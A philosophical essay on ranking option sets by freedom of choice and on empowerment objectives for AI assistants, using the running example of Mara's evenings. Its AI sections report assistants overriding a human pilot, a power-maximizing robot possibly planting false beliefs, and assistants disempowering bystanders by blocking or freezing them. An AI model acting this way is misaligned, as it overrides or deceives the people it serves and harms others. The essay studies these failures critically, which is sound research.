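Sen has a different argument that unused options matter, which Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, traces to Sen's *Equality of What?* (1980). A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but the one who is fasting could eat. If her food disappears, she can no longer fast, so she loses something even though she was not going to eat it. Doing something and choosing to do it are therefore different achievements.

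Sen builds the difference into the description of an outcome. He writes $x/S$ for choosing $x$ from the set $S$. If the set shrinks to $T$ and she still chooses $x$, she now achieves $x/T$, which may be worth less. On this description, the proof of the dominance argument fails, because $x/S$ and $x/T$ are different outcomes and the larger set no longer contains the outcomes in the smaller one. Sen needs a separate claim that choosing something from a larger set is at least as good as choosing it from a smaller one. This is plausible for the fast but false for the dinner invitation, because staying at home was better before the invitation came.

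People who hold different theories of well-being can agree that fasting differs from starving, but for different reasons. A desire theorist can say that the person who fasts wanted to, perhaps for religious reasons, and that starving does not satisfy this desire. An objective-list theorist can say that self-denial exercises autonomy. A hedonist sees a difference only if the two people feel different, as they very likely do. None of them needs to count options to reach these answers.

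Sen thinks that the extent of choice matters as well as its existence, but the fasting example shows only that having some choice matters. One available meal is enough to make going without food a fast, and a second restaurant does not make it more of one. Similarly, Mara would have chosen an evening with her book if she could have gone to the choir, but she would also have chosen it if her only alternative were a television channel she might seriously consider watching. Sen thinks we have to weight the different things a person is able to do and be, a problem he calls "inescapably evaluational", so he does not expect the size of a set of options to settle how much it is worth.

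## Counting options: the theorem of Pattanaik and Xu

If every option had the same weight, a helper could simply count options, and the evaluative problem that Sen calls inescapable would go away. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) state three plausible-sounding axioms about freedom of choice and prove that the only ranking of option sets that satisfies all three is the ranking by number of options. This is called the *cardinality ranking*, since the cardinality of a set is the number of things in it.

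### The axioms

In symbols, $A \succsim B$ means that set $A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as set $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it offers more, and $A \sim B$ means that they offer the same amount. Every set ranks level with itself, and the ranking is transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. The axioms are:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations:* $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any options $x$ and $y$. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom of choice.
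- *Strict monotonicity:* $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ for any two different options. Having two options beats having only one of them.
- *Independence:* if $z$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ if and only if $A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}$. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing it again.

Counting satisfies these axioms, since one equals one, two is more than one, and adding one to each of two numbers doesn't change which is larger. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that no other ranking satisfies them.

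### Why only the number can matter

Consider four things Mara might do in the evening: read, sing in the choir, watch a television channel or use a betting site. The axioms imply that {reading, choir} and {channel, betting} offer the same freedom:

1. {reading} ~ {channel}, because both sets have a single option. Add the choir to each, and by independence {reading, choir} ~ {channel, choir}.
2. {choir} ~ {betting}, for the same reason. Add the channel to each, and {channel, choir} ~ {channel, betting}.
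3. By transitivity, {reading, choir} ~ {channel, betting}.

We have replaced both of the original options without changing the amount of freedom or considering what any of the options was like.

The general proof repeats this trick. Suppose that all sets of $n$ options tie, and take any two sets $A$ and $B$ with $n+1$ options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of $n$ options, which tie, so by independence $A$ and $B$ also tie. If they share no option, we can make a new set $C$ by replacing one option in $B$ with one from $A$. $C$ shares an option with each of them, so it ties with both, and they therefore tie with each other. All sets of one option tie, so all sets of two do, and therefore all sets of three, and so on.

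We still have to show that larger sets rank higher. By strict monotonicity, {reading, choir} ≻ {reading}. Adding the channel to both sides gives {reading, choir, channel} ≻ {reading, channel}. Since all pairs tie and all triples tie, every triple ranks above every pair. The same argument works at each size.

Including her reading, Mara has seven options in P, five in R and three in Q. The cardinality ranking therefore puts P first, with its six near-copies of a channel, R second, with its four ways of losing her savings, and Q last, with the choir and a pottery class she can't get to. Unlike the dominance argument, the axioms settle every comparison. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, notes that they do this although none of them requires all sets to be comparable.

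### Which axiom does the work

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and they criticize one of their own axioms, independence, for ignoring how similar the options are. Their theorem is better understood as a challenge than as an argument for measuring freedom by counting options. Anyone who finds counting too crude has to reject at least one of the axioms, and it matters which one, because the axioms contribute very different amounts to the result.

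The theorem depends little on strict monotonicity. Foster weakens it to require only that a second option does not reduce freedom, and finds that only one other ranking becomes possible, on which all sets tie. If he also weakens independence, so that adding a common option must preserve a ranking but removing one need not, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. With a cap of four, P and R tie, and both still rank above Q. With a cap of three, all of Mara's sets tie. A cap may appeal to people who think a person needs enough options rather than as many as possible, but a capped count ignores what the options are, just as the full count does.

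Without indifference between no-choice situations, the other two axioms no longer single out counting. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, a comparison of several ways to rank option sets, points out that they hold if we give each option any positive weight and add up the weights. As we saw earlier, such sums can put any of Mara's three sets first. Klemisch-Ahlert also proves that one set has at least as high a total as another on *every* positive weighting only if it contains the other. So the comparisons on which all these weightings agree are exactly those that the dominance argument already provided. To get a complete ranking, Pattanaik and Xu need the no-choice axiom, which makes all the weights equal.

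This is a problem for a designer who counts options to avoid weighing them, because counting is also a way of weighing, one that gives the choir and a betting site equal weight.

### One wretched option and one excellent one

The no-choice axiom implies that someone whose only option guarantees her enough to eat and her basic liberties is no freer than someone whose only option involves starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. Klemisch-Ahlert objects that we should not judge these two people equally free. Sen also rejects the axiom, because he thinks that how free we are depends partly on what we would prefer to do.

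Defenders reply that neither person has any choice. Gustafsson quotes the philosopher Martin van Hees, who writes that "if I am offered only one option, then I have no real choice", and cites Ian Carter for the same idea. Gustafsson says that it may well be better to be stuck with the good option, but that this cannot be because it gives better freedom of choice, since neither option gives any.

The two sides may be talking about different things. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that economists and philosophers have either overlooked the distinction between freedom and freedom of choice or drawn it wrongly, and that a person can gain one without gaining the other. Someone whose only option is a well-fed life with her liberties intact seems free in many ways, even if she didn't choose that life. Her liberties will presumably give her further choices later,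 but a count of today's options leaves those out. The axiom is hard to deny if it is only about whether she has a choice now.

Foster explains the axiom's appeal differently. He says it suits someone who knows almost nothing about the options. If we could not tell them apart, we could do little except count them. He adds that once we know a person's preferences, supporters of the axiom have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

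Mara's designer does not know which theory of well-being is true, but she can still know a great deal about the options, so her uncertainty does not put her in this position. She does not have to choose between hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory to know that starving under severe restrictions is normally worse for a person than eating well and being free.

### How a new option relates to the old ones

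Strict monotonicity requires that a second option always adds some freedom, no matter how bad it is, which is stronger than requiring that an added option does no harm. Sen's counterexample, which Gustafsson quotes, is a second car much like the one already on offer except that its gearbox is defective. A person could reasonably say that her opportunities are no better, because she could not do better with the second car than with the first. Gustafsson allows that adding a clearly worse option increases the *amount* of freedom of choice in some trivial sense, but he denies that it increases the intrinsic value of that freedom.

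Independence requires a new option to make the same difference to the comparison whatever is already in the two sets. Similarity is the usual reason to doubt this, since a red car seems to add less for somebody who already has a blue one than for somebody who has only a train. But options can be related in other ways. Suppose one person can only go without food and another can only eat soup, and we offer each of them bread. The second person now has a choice of dinners. The first can now eat, and if she still goes without food, she is fasting rather than starving. The two people were equally free at the start according to the no-choice axiom, and independence implies that they are equally free afterwards, though the bread has changed much more for the first.

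The axioms could still be correct as claims about the extent of a person's freedom of choice. In a survey of this literature, *Freedom of Opportunity*, Ryan (2012) separates rankings of the extent of freedom from rankings of its value, and puts counting among the first. A person could consistently hold that the bread gave both people exactly one more option, that this is all "extent" means, and that how much the option matters is a separate question. But for anyone who wants to help, how much the option matters is then the important question.

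### Freedom and well-being are different rankings

Now suppose we read $A \succsim B$ as "having $A$ is at least as good for Mara as having $B$". Let the choir be worth 5 to her, a television channel 2 and a concert 9, and suppose that she always takes the best option and that having or making a choice costs her nothing. Then all three axioms fail:

| Option sets | Value for Mara | Axiom that fails |
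|---|---|---|
| {choir} and {channel} | 5 and 2 | Indifference between no-choice situations |
| {choir, channel} and {choir} | 5 and 5 | Strict monotonicity |
| {choir, concert} and {channel, concert} | 9 and 9 | Independence |

Independence fails because the choir alone ranks above the channel alone, but the two sets tie once the concert is added to each. The numbers could stand for pleasure, satisfied desires or the goods on a list, so on these assumptions supporters of all three theories have the same reasons to reject the axioms. Counting therefore does badly on the acceptance test. It favours no theory over the others, but only in the way that drawing lots favours none.

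Counting also lets poor options add up. The choir ties with each of two channels separately but loses to the pair. Foster points out that a ranking by quality would never do this. Mara can watch only one channel at a time, so if the choir is at least as good as each channel, it is at least as good as a choice between them. Foster also derives such a ranking from axioms. The main change is to replace indifference between no-choice situations with a condition that ranks single options as the person does. This condition, a rule against poor options adding up, and weaker forms of the other two axioms together allow only the *indirect utility ranking*, which compares sets by their best member according to one preference ordering.

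Even that ranking assumes that Mara does the choosing and makes no mistakes. If a mortal enemy picked from her menu, as Foster imagines, each new option could only hurt her. Foster also reports the economist Walter Bossert's objection that Pattanaik and Xu presume there is no chance of an undesirable option coming about unintentionally. Mara has four betting sites on her phone and might end up gambling without intending to.

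### Two ways to connect them

So an assistant that counts options needs a further claim to get from "this set offers more freedom of choice" to "this set is better for her".

One bridge is the claim that freedom of choice is itself part of a good life. Hedonists reject it, so it fails the premise test. It also requires more information than the theorem provides. The axioms fix only the order of the sets, and the logarithm of the count, or its square, would produce the same order. Someone who thinks that Mara's freedom and her friendships both matter cannot learn from the theorem how much friendship four extra options are worth.

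The other link between freedom and welfare is that more options give a person a better chance of getting something good. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) insist that freedom and welfare are distinct, since the slave of a benevolent master may have high welfare and no power. But they prove a connection between the two. They assume that a person always gets the option she likes best in her set, and that every ranking of the outcomes without ties is equally likely to be hers. Then, for any number $r$, a larger set gives her at least as good a chance of getting one of her top $r$ outcomes.

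There are 13 possible evenings in Mara's case, counting the pottery class. If all rankings of them are equally likely, a set of $k$ options contains her favourite with probability $k/13$, and the best option in the set has an average rank of $14/(k+1)$.

| Set | Options | Chance that it contains her favourite | Average place of its best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 54% | 1.75 |
| R | 5 | 38% | 2.33 |
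| Q | 3 | 23% | 3.5 |

This gives a helper a reason to count, but the assumption is very hard to believe about Mara or anyone else. It implies a 31% chance that her favourite evening is one of the four on which she loses her savings, and only an 8% chance that it is the choir. It also implies that her opinions of six nearly identical channels are unrelated. Someone who likes one of them would probably like the others about as much and rank them close together, but if all rankings are equally likely, the chance that the six channels occupy consecutive places is about 1 in 215.

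Assigning equal probabilities to Mara's possible preferences is a guess about what she likes, although the designer might say she is declining to guess, and it leads to a definite recommendation to buy the television channels. Because these probabilities are about preferences, a hedonist who wanted to use the same argument would have to assume that every ranking of the 13 evenings by pleasure is equally likely and that Mara will choose the most pleasant evening she can have. The woman who took the prestigious job did not choose her most pleasant option.

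## Empowerment: counting reachable outcomes in AI assistants

AI researchers who want an assistant to enlarge people's options have mostly used empowerment rather than a plain count of reachable outcomes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as something an animal or a robot might pursue for itself. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes their examples. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and so more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Klyubin and his colleagues suggested that creatures that seek control over their surroundings may survive better. This hypothesis about survival could be true even if control did nothing for a creature's well-being.

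### Empowerment as channel capacity

Empowerment is calculated as a *channel capacity*, the measure engineers use for how much information a telephone line can carry. A person's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. If we could work out what Mara did from how her evening turned out, her actions made a large difference. We couldn't infer anything about her actions if the evening would have been the same whatever she did.

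Du and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Here $A$ is what the person does and $S'$ is the state of the world some fixed number of steps later. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is sure to happen has none. $H(S')$ is our uncertainty about the later state before we know what she does, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference, $I(A; S')$, is the *mutual information* between her actions and the outcome. We take the maximum over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions, so the result depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

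Now suppose that every action leads to one state for certain, and that she can reach $k$ different states.

1. Once we know her action, we know the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S')$.
2. Uncertainty about which of $k$ states will occur is greatest when they are all equally likely, and it is then $\log_2 k$ bits.
3. She can make them equally likely by picking one action for each state and choosing among those $k$ actions at random.

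Her empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$, which rises with $k$, so empowerment ranks option sets in the same order as the cardinality ranking. Mara has 2.81 bits with P, 2.32 with R and 1.58 with Q, or only 1 bit with Q if the assistant's model of the world records that she cannot climb the stairs. The formula gives a choir and a betting site the same weight, so in this case it has all the problems of counting.

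Empowerment and the number of options can favor different choices when an action might fail. Suppose the assistant's attempt to install P would fail half the time and leave Mara with only her book, while Q is certain to work. The attempt gives her four options on average, against three for Q, so an assistant that maximizes the expected number of options will try for P. But the attempt gives her only 1.40 bits on average, against 1.58 for Q, so an assistant that maximizes expected empowerment will choose Q. The logarithm makes a second option worth as much as the third and fourth together, and none of the three theories of well-being implies this weighting.

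Empowerment also falls when a person's actions have unreliable effects. If Mara chooses between her book and the choir by voice, and the assistant mishears her one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If it mishears her half the time, she has none, because the outcome no longer depends on what she says. A hedonist will not mind the loss if Mara enjoys both evenings equally, but an objective-list theorist whose list includes autonomy may think she has lost something important.

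### From random movements to actual habits

In 2020, Du and colleagues introduced AvE, to their knowledge the first system to help real people by increasing their empowerment. The assistant's reward adds an ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, to the person's empowerment multiplied by a coefficient the designer chooses.

In one experiment, heavy blocks that an assistant could move trapped a simulated person on a grid. One version of the assistant maximized her empowerment, and another tried to infer her goal. When she started in the center and the inferring assistant had only two possible goals to consider, one of them correct, she always reached her goal with either version. She took 2.57 steps on average with the inferring assistant and 4.8 with the empowerment assistant. When the true goal was missing from its list, the inferring assistant succeeded only 55% of the time,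 while the empowerment assistant still succeeded every time. The inferring assistant sometimes put a block on top of her goal, and she then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about what she wanted. This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without knowing a person's goal, although reaching her goal was the only thing that counted as a benefit.

Empowerment is slow to compute, so Du and colleagues used a proxy in their study with real users. The assistant simulates random actions and measures the variance of the states they lead to. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. If the outcomes are positions in a corridor, two equally likely positions ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while ten positions one metre apart have a variance of 8.25. This proxy might suit someone who thinks six similar channels should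 count for less than a choir, but the designer would first have to give channels and choirs numerical coordinates.

The users played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, and succeeded more often with the assistant's help. But a commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that, in the same paper, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover if the coefficient on empowerment was too high. A hovering craft can still reach many places, and landing rules most of them out. The post's author replies that the game is too short to be a fair test, and that a safe landing would preserve more options than hovering if fuel were limited and the pilot could live for years afterward.

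*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced ESR, a method that estimates empowerment from data. A neural network learns which states tend to follow each of the person's actions, so the designer does not need to simulate the world. This made the approach practical in more complicated settings, such as the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. ESR also drops the maximum from the formula and measures *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. The paper presents this as an advantage because the assistant then helps people reach the states they want instead of all possible states.

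The change is large for Mara. Suppose that with P she would read on nine evenings out of ten and split the rest equally among the six channels. With Q, she would read half the time and sing half the time. With R, she would read half the time and split the other evenings equally among the four betting sites. If we look at one evening at a time and each action always has the same result, her effective empowerment is the entropy of her actions.

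| Set | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.81 | 0.73 |
| Q | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| R | 2.32 | 2.00 |

The channels now count for little because she rarely watches them, and the pottery class counts for nothing because she never gets there. But R comes first because she gambles often and on several sites. If she loved the choir so much that she went every evening, we could always predict what she would do, so her effective empowerment would be zero, even though her life might be going very well on any of the three theories.

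The paper proves that effective empowerment can help people get what they want, but the proof assumes that every pattern of rewards over the possible states is equally likely. This is much like assuming that all rankings of Mara's evenings are equally likely.

### What 18 programmers preferred

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to stop earlier.

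The method cuts off a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. It extends the continuation as long as the probability of the whole continuation stays above a threshold, then trains the assistant to write that much and no more. This relates to empowerment because predictable actions carry little information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the person's next action, so if a model can predict what she will type, typing it gives her little influence over the result. The assistant types it for her, and she reaches her next real decision sooner.

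The user study had 18 participants. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the same small language model. One was trained with Empower. The other did not have this training, and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
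|---|---|---|
| Participants who would more enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per user | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$), but the difference in relevance was not ($p = 0.24$). Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but users rejected more than 90% of suggestions from each assistant.

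A summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. This is plausible, but people may simply have liked shorter and less frequent interruptions. The study with people did not include an assistant that had learned to make short suggestions in some other way. Ellis and colleagues tested several such assistants with another language model playing the programmer, and Empower did better than all of them.

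The result is weak evidence about well-being on any theory. Participants said which assistant they would enjoy using more, which gives a hedonist some evidence about expected pleasure but doesn't measure how much they enjoyed the work. A desire theorist learns that most of them preferred one assistant for a short task. An objective-list theorist might hope that the programmers achieved more because they made the important decisions themselves, but the survey did not cover this. The study also doesn't show that people benefit from having more options, because a programmer can write the same programs with either assistant or with neither.

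Applying the same rule outside programming would also be risky. Boilerplate code is both predictable and dull, so few programmers mind if a machine writes it. But Mara's reading is the most predictable part of her evening, and she would lose something she enjoys if an assistant did it for her.

### Heitzig and Potham's count of goals

Channel capacity does not mention goals. Heitzig and Potham regard this as a weakness, because they think power is largely the ability to attain goals. Their measure of one person's power has three steps. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate the probability $C_g$ that she would reach it if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. They raise each probability to a power $\zeta$ greater than 1 and add up the results. Then they take the logarithm:

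$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain the exponent $\zeta$ by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, two for each coin, and the person can give any one of them a probability of one half. If $\zeta = 1$, the sums are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$, so both choices give one bit of power. If $\zeta = 2$, the value they recommend, the certain outcomes still give one bit, but the coin tosses give $4 \times (\tfrac{1}{2})^2 = 1$, which is zero bits.

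In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. Under one axiom, which they call "Neutrality", a person's power depends on how many goals she can reach and with what probabilities, but not on which goals they are. Under another, her power increases if probability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. Suppose Mara has a 50% chance of getting into the choir if she wants that, and a 50% chance of getting a concert ticket if she wants that instead. With $\zeta = 2$, these two goals contribute $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ to the sum. An assistant that raised one chance to 90% and cut the other to 10% would increase their contribution to 0.82. The increase would be the same whichever chance it cut, even if the concert would be much better for her.

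### Which goals go on the list

Many lists of goals are possible, because a goal can be any set of states and the list only has to cover every state. These lists rank Mara's sets differently. In this table, she can reach each of her options with certainty, and the pottery class counts as one of them.

| Goals on the list | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 13 possible evenings | 2.81 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
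| Read, sing, make pottery, watch television, bet | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Every possible set of evenings | 12.99 | 12.81 | 12.95 |

Q ranks first on the second list. If we leave out the pottery class, Q ties with the others, but the designer could restore its lead by adding the goal of spending an evening in company. She would probably add that goal because she thinks company is worth having. The third list gives the same ranking as a plain count. It looks more impartial because it includes everything, from "sing or read" to "do anything except bet", but a person who can reach more evenings can satisfy more of these goals, whatever the evenings are like.

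Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so the goals would reflect what people commonly want. A desire theorist may find this a reasonable starting point. But the goods on an objective-list theorist's list may not be common goals, and any that few people think of wanting could be left out.

Hedonism is harder to fit into the model because pleasure comes in degrees, whereas in the model a person either attains a goal or does not. A designer could represent pleasure as a series of goals, such as one hour of enjoyment, two hours and so on. But each goal would count separately, so the number of goals in the series would determine how much pleasure counts compared with friendship or knowledge.

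### Parameters that need a value judgment

The formula for one person's power is only part of the objective. The robot also has to combine the power of different people at different times, and it cannot be certain what will happen. Someone has to choose a value for each of these parameters:

| Parameter | What it settles |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | How much less a goal counts if it takes longer to reach |
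| $\zeta$ | How much a reliable chance counts against a larger number of goals |
| $\xi$ | How much priority the least powerful people have |
| $\eta$ | How important it is to keep power steady over time |
| $\rho$ | How strongly to avoid uncertainty about future power |
| $\gamma_r$ | How much people's later power counts compared with their power now |
| $\beta_r$ | How single-mindedly the robot maximizes the total |

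Heitzig and Potham call all of these except $\beta_r$ normative. Choosing $\beta_r$ also requires judgment, because a robot that strongly maximizes the measure will exploit any errors in it.

$\xi$ can matter a great deal. Suppose everyone has one bit of power. If $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person, however large, can make up for taking away somebody's last bit. If $\xi = 2$, even gains to three other people can't make up for it, and if $\xi = 3$, even gains to seven can't. But a designer can set $\xi$ without taking a side between hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, because the supporters of each disagree among themselves about inequality.

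Staying neutral about $\gamma_h$ and $\zeta$ is harder because they apply within a single life. A hedonist might think that an enjoyable concert next year is as good for Mara as the same concert tonight, and that an uncertain great pleasure can be better than a safe small one. Heitzig and Potham require $\gamma_h$ to be below 1 and $\zeta$ to be above 1, so delay and unreliability always count against an option.

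They expect that the robot would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they most probably would not do so, since harm reduces people's later power. It would therefore have a reason to leave out Mara's betting sites, since losing her savings would close off many later evenings. All three theories might approve of this. But if the sites cost her nothing and only made her miserable, the robot would have no reason to leave them out unless her misery made it harder for her to reach her goals.

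Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them worse at attaining their goals. They suggest adding a penalty to discourage this. Without it, the objective would favour a kind of deception that hedonists could accept more easily than supporters of other theories of well-being, provided nobody found out.

### When the assistant affects somebody else

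An assistant that serves one person can take options away from others. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids for studying this problem, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), uses 400 generated layouts to compare the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random.

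Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts, although the difference was statistically significant only when the assistant could move any box on the grid. The highest figure came from assistants that could also freeze the bystander. When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander often gained, but the user reached her own goals less often.

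These experiments are more about fairness between people than theories of well-being, but they show that "adding options" can be a misleading description of what an assistant does. If Mara's assistant reserved the choir's only wheelchair space for her every evening, in case she wanted it, another wheelchair user might have to stay at home.

### Whether people want fun or the power to have it

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest case for the objective. It argues that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence usually help people get whatever they ultimately want, and concludes that a safe AI can simply empower us without learning a detailed model of human values. This resembles Rawls's argument for primary goods, but the post also tries to explain many of our values, including curiosity, social status and even fun, as products of empowerment. For example, it claims that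 video games are fun because they give players an exaggerated sense of control.

One commenter replies that this could mean either that people want empowerment by nature and learn that fun and status are ways to get it, or that people want fun and status by nature because evolution favored desires that tended to lead to empowerment. The commenter accepts the second claim but rejects the first, since people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it will increase their power. If people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, then an AI that aims only to empower them has a different goal from theirs.

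The post's author replies that he mostly means the second claim. He says evolution's selection for reproductive success led to a drive for empowerment, which then led to curiosity and fun. But this concedes the commenter's point, because a desire may have evolved because it was useful without being a desire for anything useful. People presumably enjoy sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but they don't usually eat cake for the calories.

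The author also argues that, over a long enough period, maximizing a person's empowerment leads to nearly the same plans as maximizing whatever she values. Several commenters object that an AI with this objective would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. One gives the example of tourists on a submarine trip, who have very few options while they are under water. The author replies that many such purchases exchange one kind of power for another. A submarine trip, for example, makes a good story and so brings social influence. But he admits that some purchases do not, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, and that an AI optimizing purely for empowerment would always choose long-term power over a short-term gain. This is why the title includes the word "almost". He suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

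That division of labour requires somebody to decide how much of Mara's money to spend on a concert tonight and how much on keeping her options open. A desire theorist would look at how much she wants each, and an objective-list theorist would ask what the concert would contribute to her life. A hedonist cannot treat short-term pleasure as a small exception, because a pleasant life is made up of pleasant moments, and the options Mara keeps open are good for her only if she eventually uses them for something she enjoys.

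## Deciding what counts as one option

The counts of seven, five and three for P, R and Q come from a list that treats each television channel as a separate option and an evening with the choir as only one. A different list would be just as accurate. The six channels are nearly identical, so we could count them as a single option, "watch television". And if the choir lets Mara ask for one song each evening from a book of twelve, we could count going to the choir as twelve options, one for each song.

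| Set | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 14 |

The cardinality ranking has reversed, though nothing has changed in Mara's life or in what the assistant would do for her. Merging the channels would have been enough on its own to put Q ahead of P, by three to two, and so would splitting the choir, by fourteen to seven.

### How far redescription can go

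Suppose set $A$ has more options than set $B$, but $B$ has one option that $A$ lacks. If we split that option into enough versions, $B$ will have more. We can always split it, since two evenings at the choir can differ in the song, where Mara sits or the minute she arrives. This can't happen when $A$ contains everything in $B$, because any splitting or merging of $B$'s options then happens in $A$ too, so $A$ never ends up with fewer. Therefore, the only comparisons that hold under every redescription are those the dominance argument already settled, about 6% of the pairs in Mara's case.

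Pattanaik and Xu's theorem can't be used to decide what counts as one option, because it takes the list of options as given. Foster likewise starts his survey from a finite "universal set" of alternatives. Counting satisfies the three axioms on either of Mara's lists. Strict monotonicity applies to different options, but it doesn't determine whether two channels are different. Foster calls the cardinality ranking's arbitrariness "profound" and thinks it is a strong reason to use information about how desirable the options are.

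The argument that a larger set is more likely to contain Mara's favourite evening has the same weakness. With the second list's 19 possible evenings, P's chance of containing it falls from 54% to 11% and Q's rises from 23% to 74%.

This is a familiar problem for anyone who assigns equal probabilities out of ignorance. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example with two choices and two states of the world. One choice is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is worth 1 and 7. If the states are equally likely, the choices are worth 5 and 4 on average. If we instead describe the second state as two states with the same payoffs, and give all three states equal probability, the averages become 4 and 5.

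Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for choosing under ignorance has this problem. In outline:

1. A choice worth (2, 1) in two states ties with one worth (1, 2), by symmetry.
2. Split the second state. If splitting makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) still ties with (1, 2, 2).
3. Add a third choice worth (2, 2, 1). It ties with (1, 2, 2), by symmetry again, and so it ties with (2, 1, 1) as well.
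4. But (2, 2, 1) is better than (2, 1, 1) in one state and no worse in the others, so it should win.

This result concerns choice under ignorance, and some ways of ranking option sets are unaffected by splitting, so a defender of counting cannot dismiss the objection by saying that every rule shares the fault. For example, the indirect utility ranking compares sets by their best options. If the twelve versions of a choir evening are equally good for Mara, her best option is exactly as good as it was before we split the evening. On each theory of well-being, the facts about Mara also settle whether P or Q serves her better, however we word the list. Counting gives two different answers depending on the wording, so at least one of them must be wrong on any given theory.

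### Broome's rule

The designer needs a rule for when two outcomes count as different. Philosophers of decision theory have also looked for such a rule, though for another purpose. In an example of Sen's, a guest offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only the two smaller pieces, she takes the smallest. She seems to prefer the middle piece to the smallest in the first case and the smallest to the middle in the second. But she is being polite by leaving the largest piece each time, and the inconsistency disappears if we describe her choice in both cases as "the second-largest piece".

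Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine defending the axioms of rational choice by redescribing outcomes. The danger is that a clever enough redescription will make any choice consistent with the axioms. They quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who complained that with this much flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero".

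In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome counts two outcomes as different options when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one, and otherwise counts them as the same option. This gives sensible results in easy cases. If two of Mara's channels show the same programmes and differ only in their number on the remote control, they are one option. The songs may be several options, since it is reasonable to prefer a hymn to a sea shanty.

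However, applying the rule requires a view about which preferences are rational. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits with the person's other preferences. Mara could consistently prefer channels with low numbers, so in this sense almost any difference separates two options, and the list has no obvious end. Gustafsson has a similar worry about a variant of Broome's rule, which treats outcomes as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks using it to distinguish states of the world would probably "explode" their number.

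In a thick sense, a preference is rational only if the person has good reason for it. This keeps the list short, but the designer now has to judge that songs are worth caring about and channel numbers are not. The three theories disagree about some of these judgments. A hedonist, for example, will say that Mara's own good gives her no reason to prefer a true story to an equally enjoyable false one.

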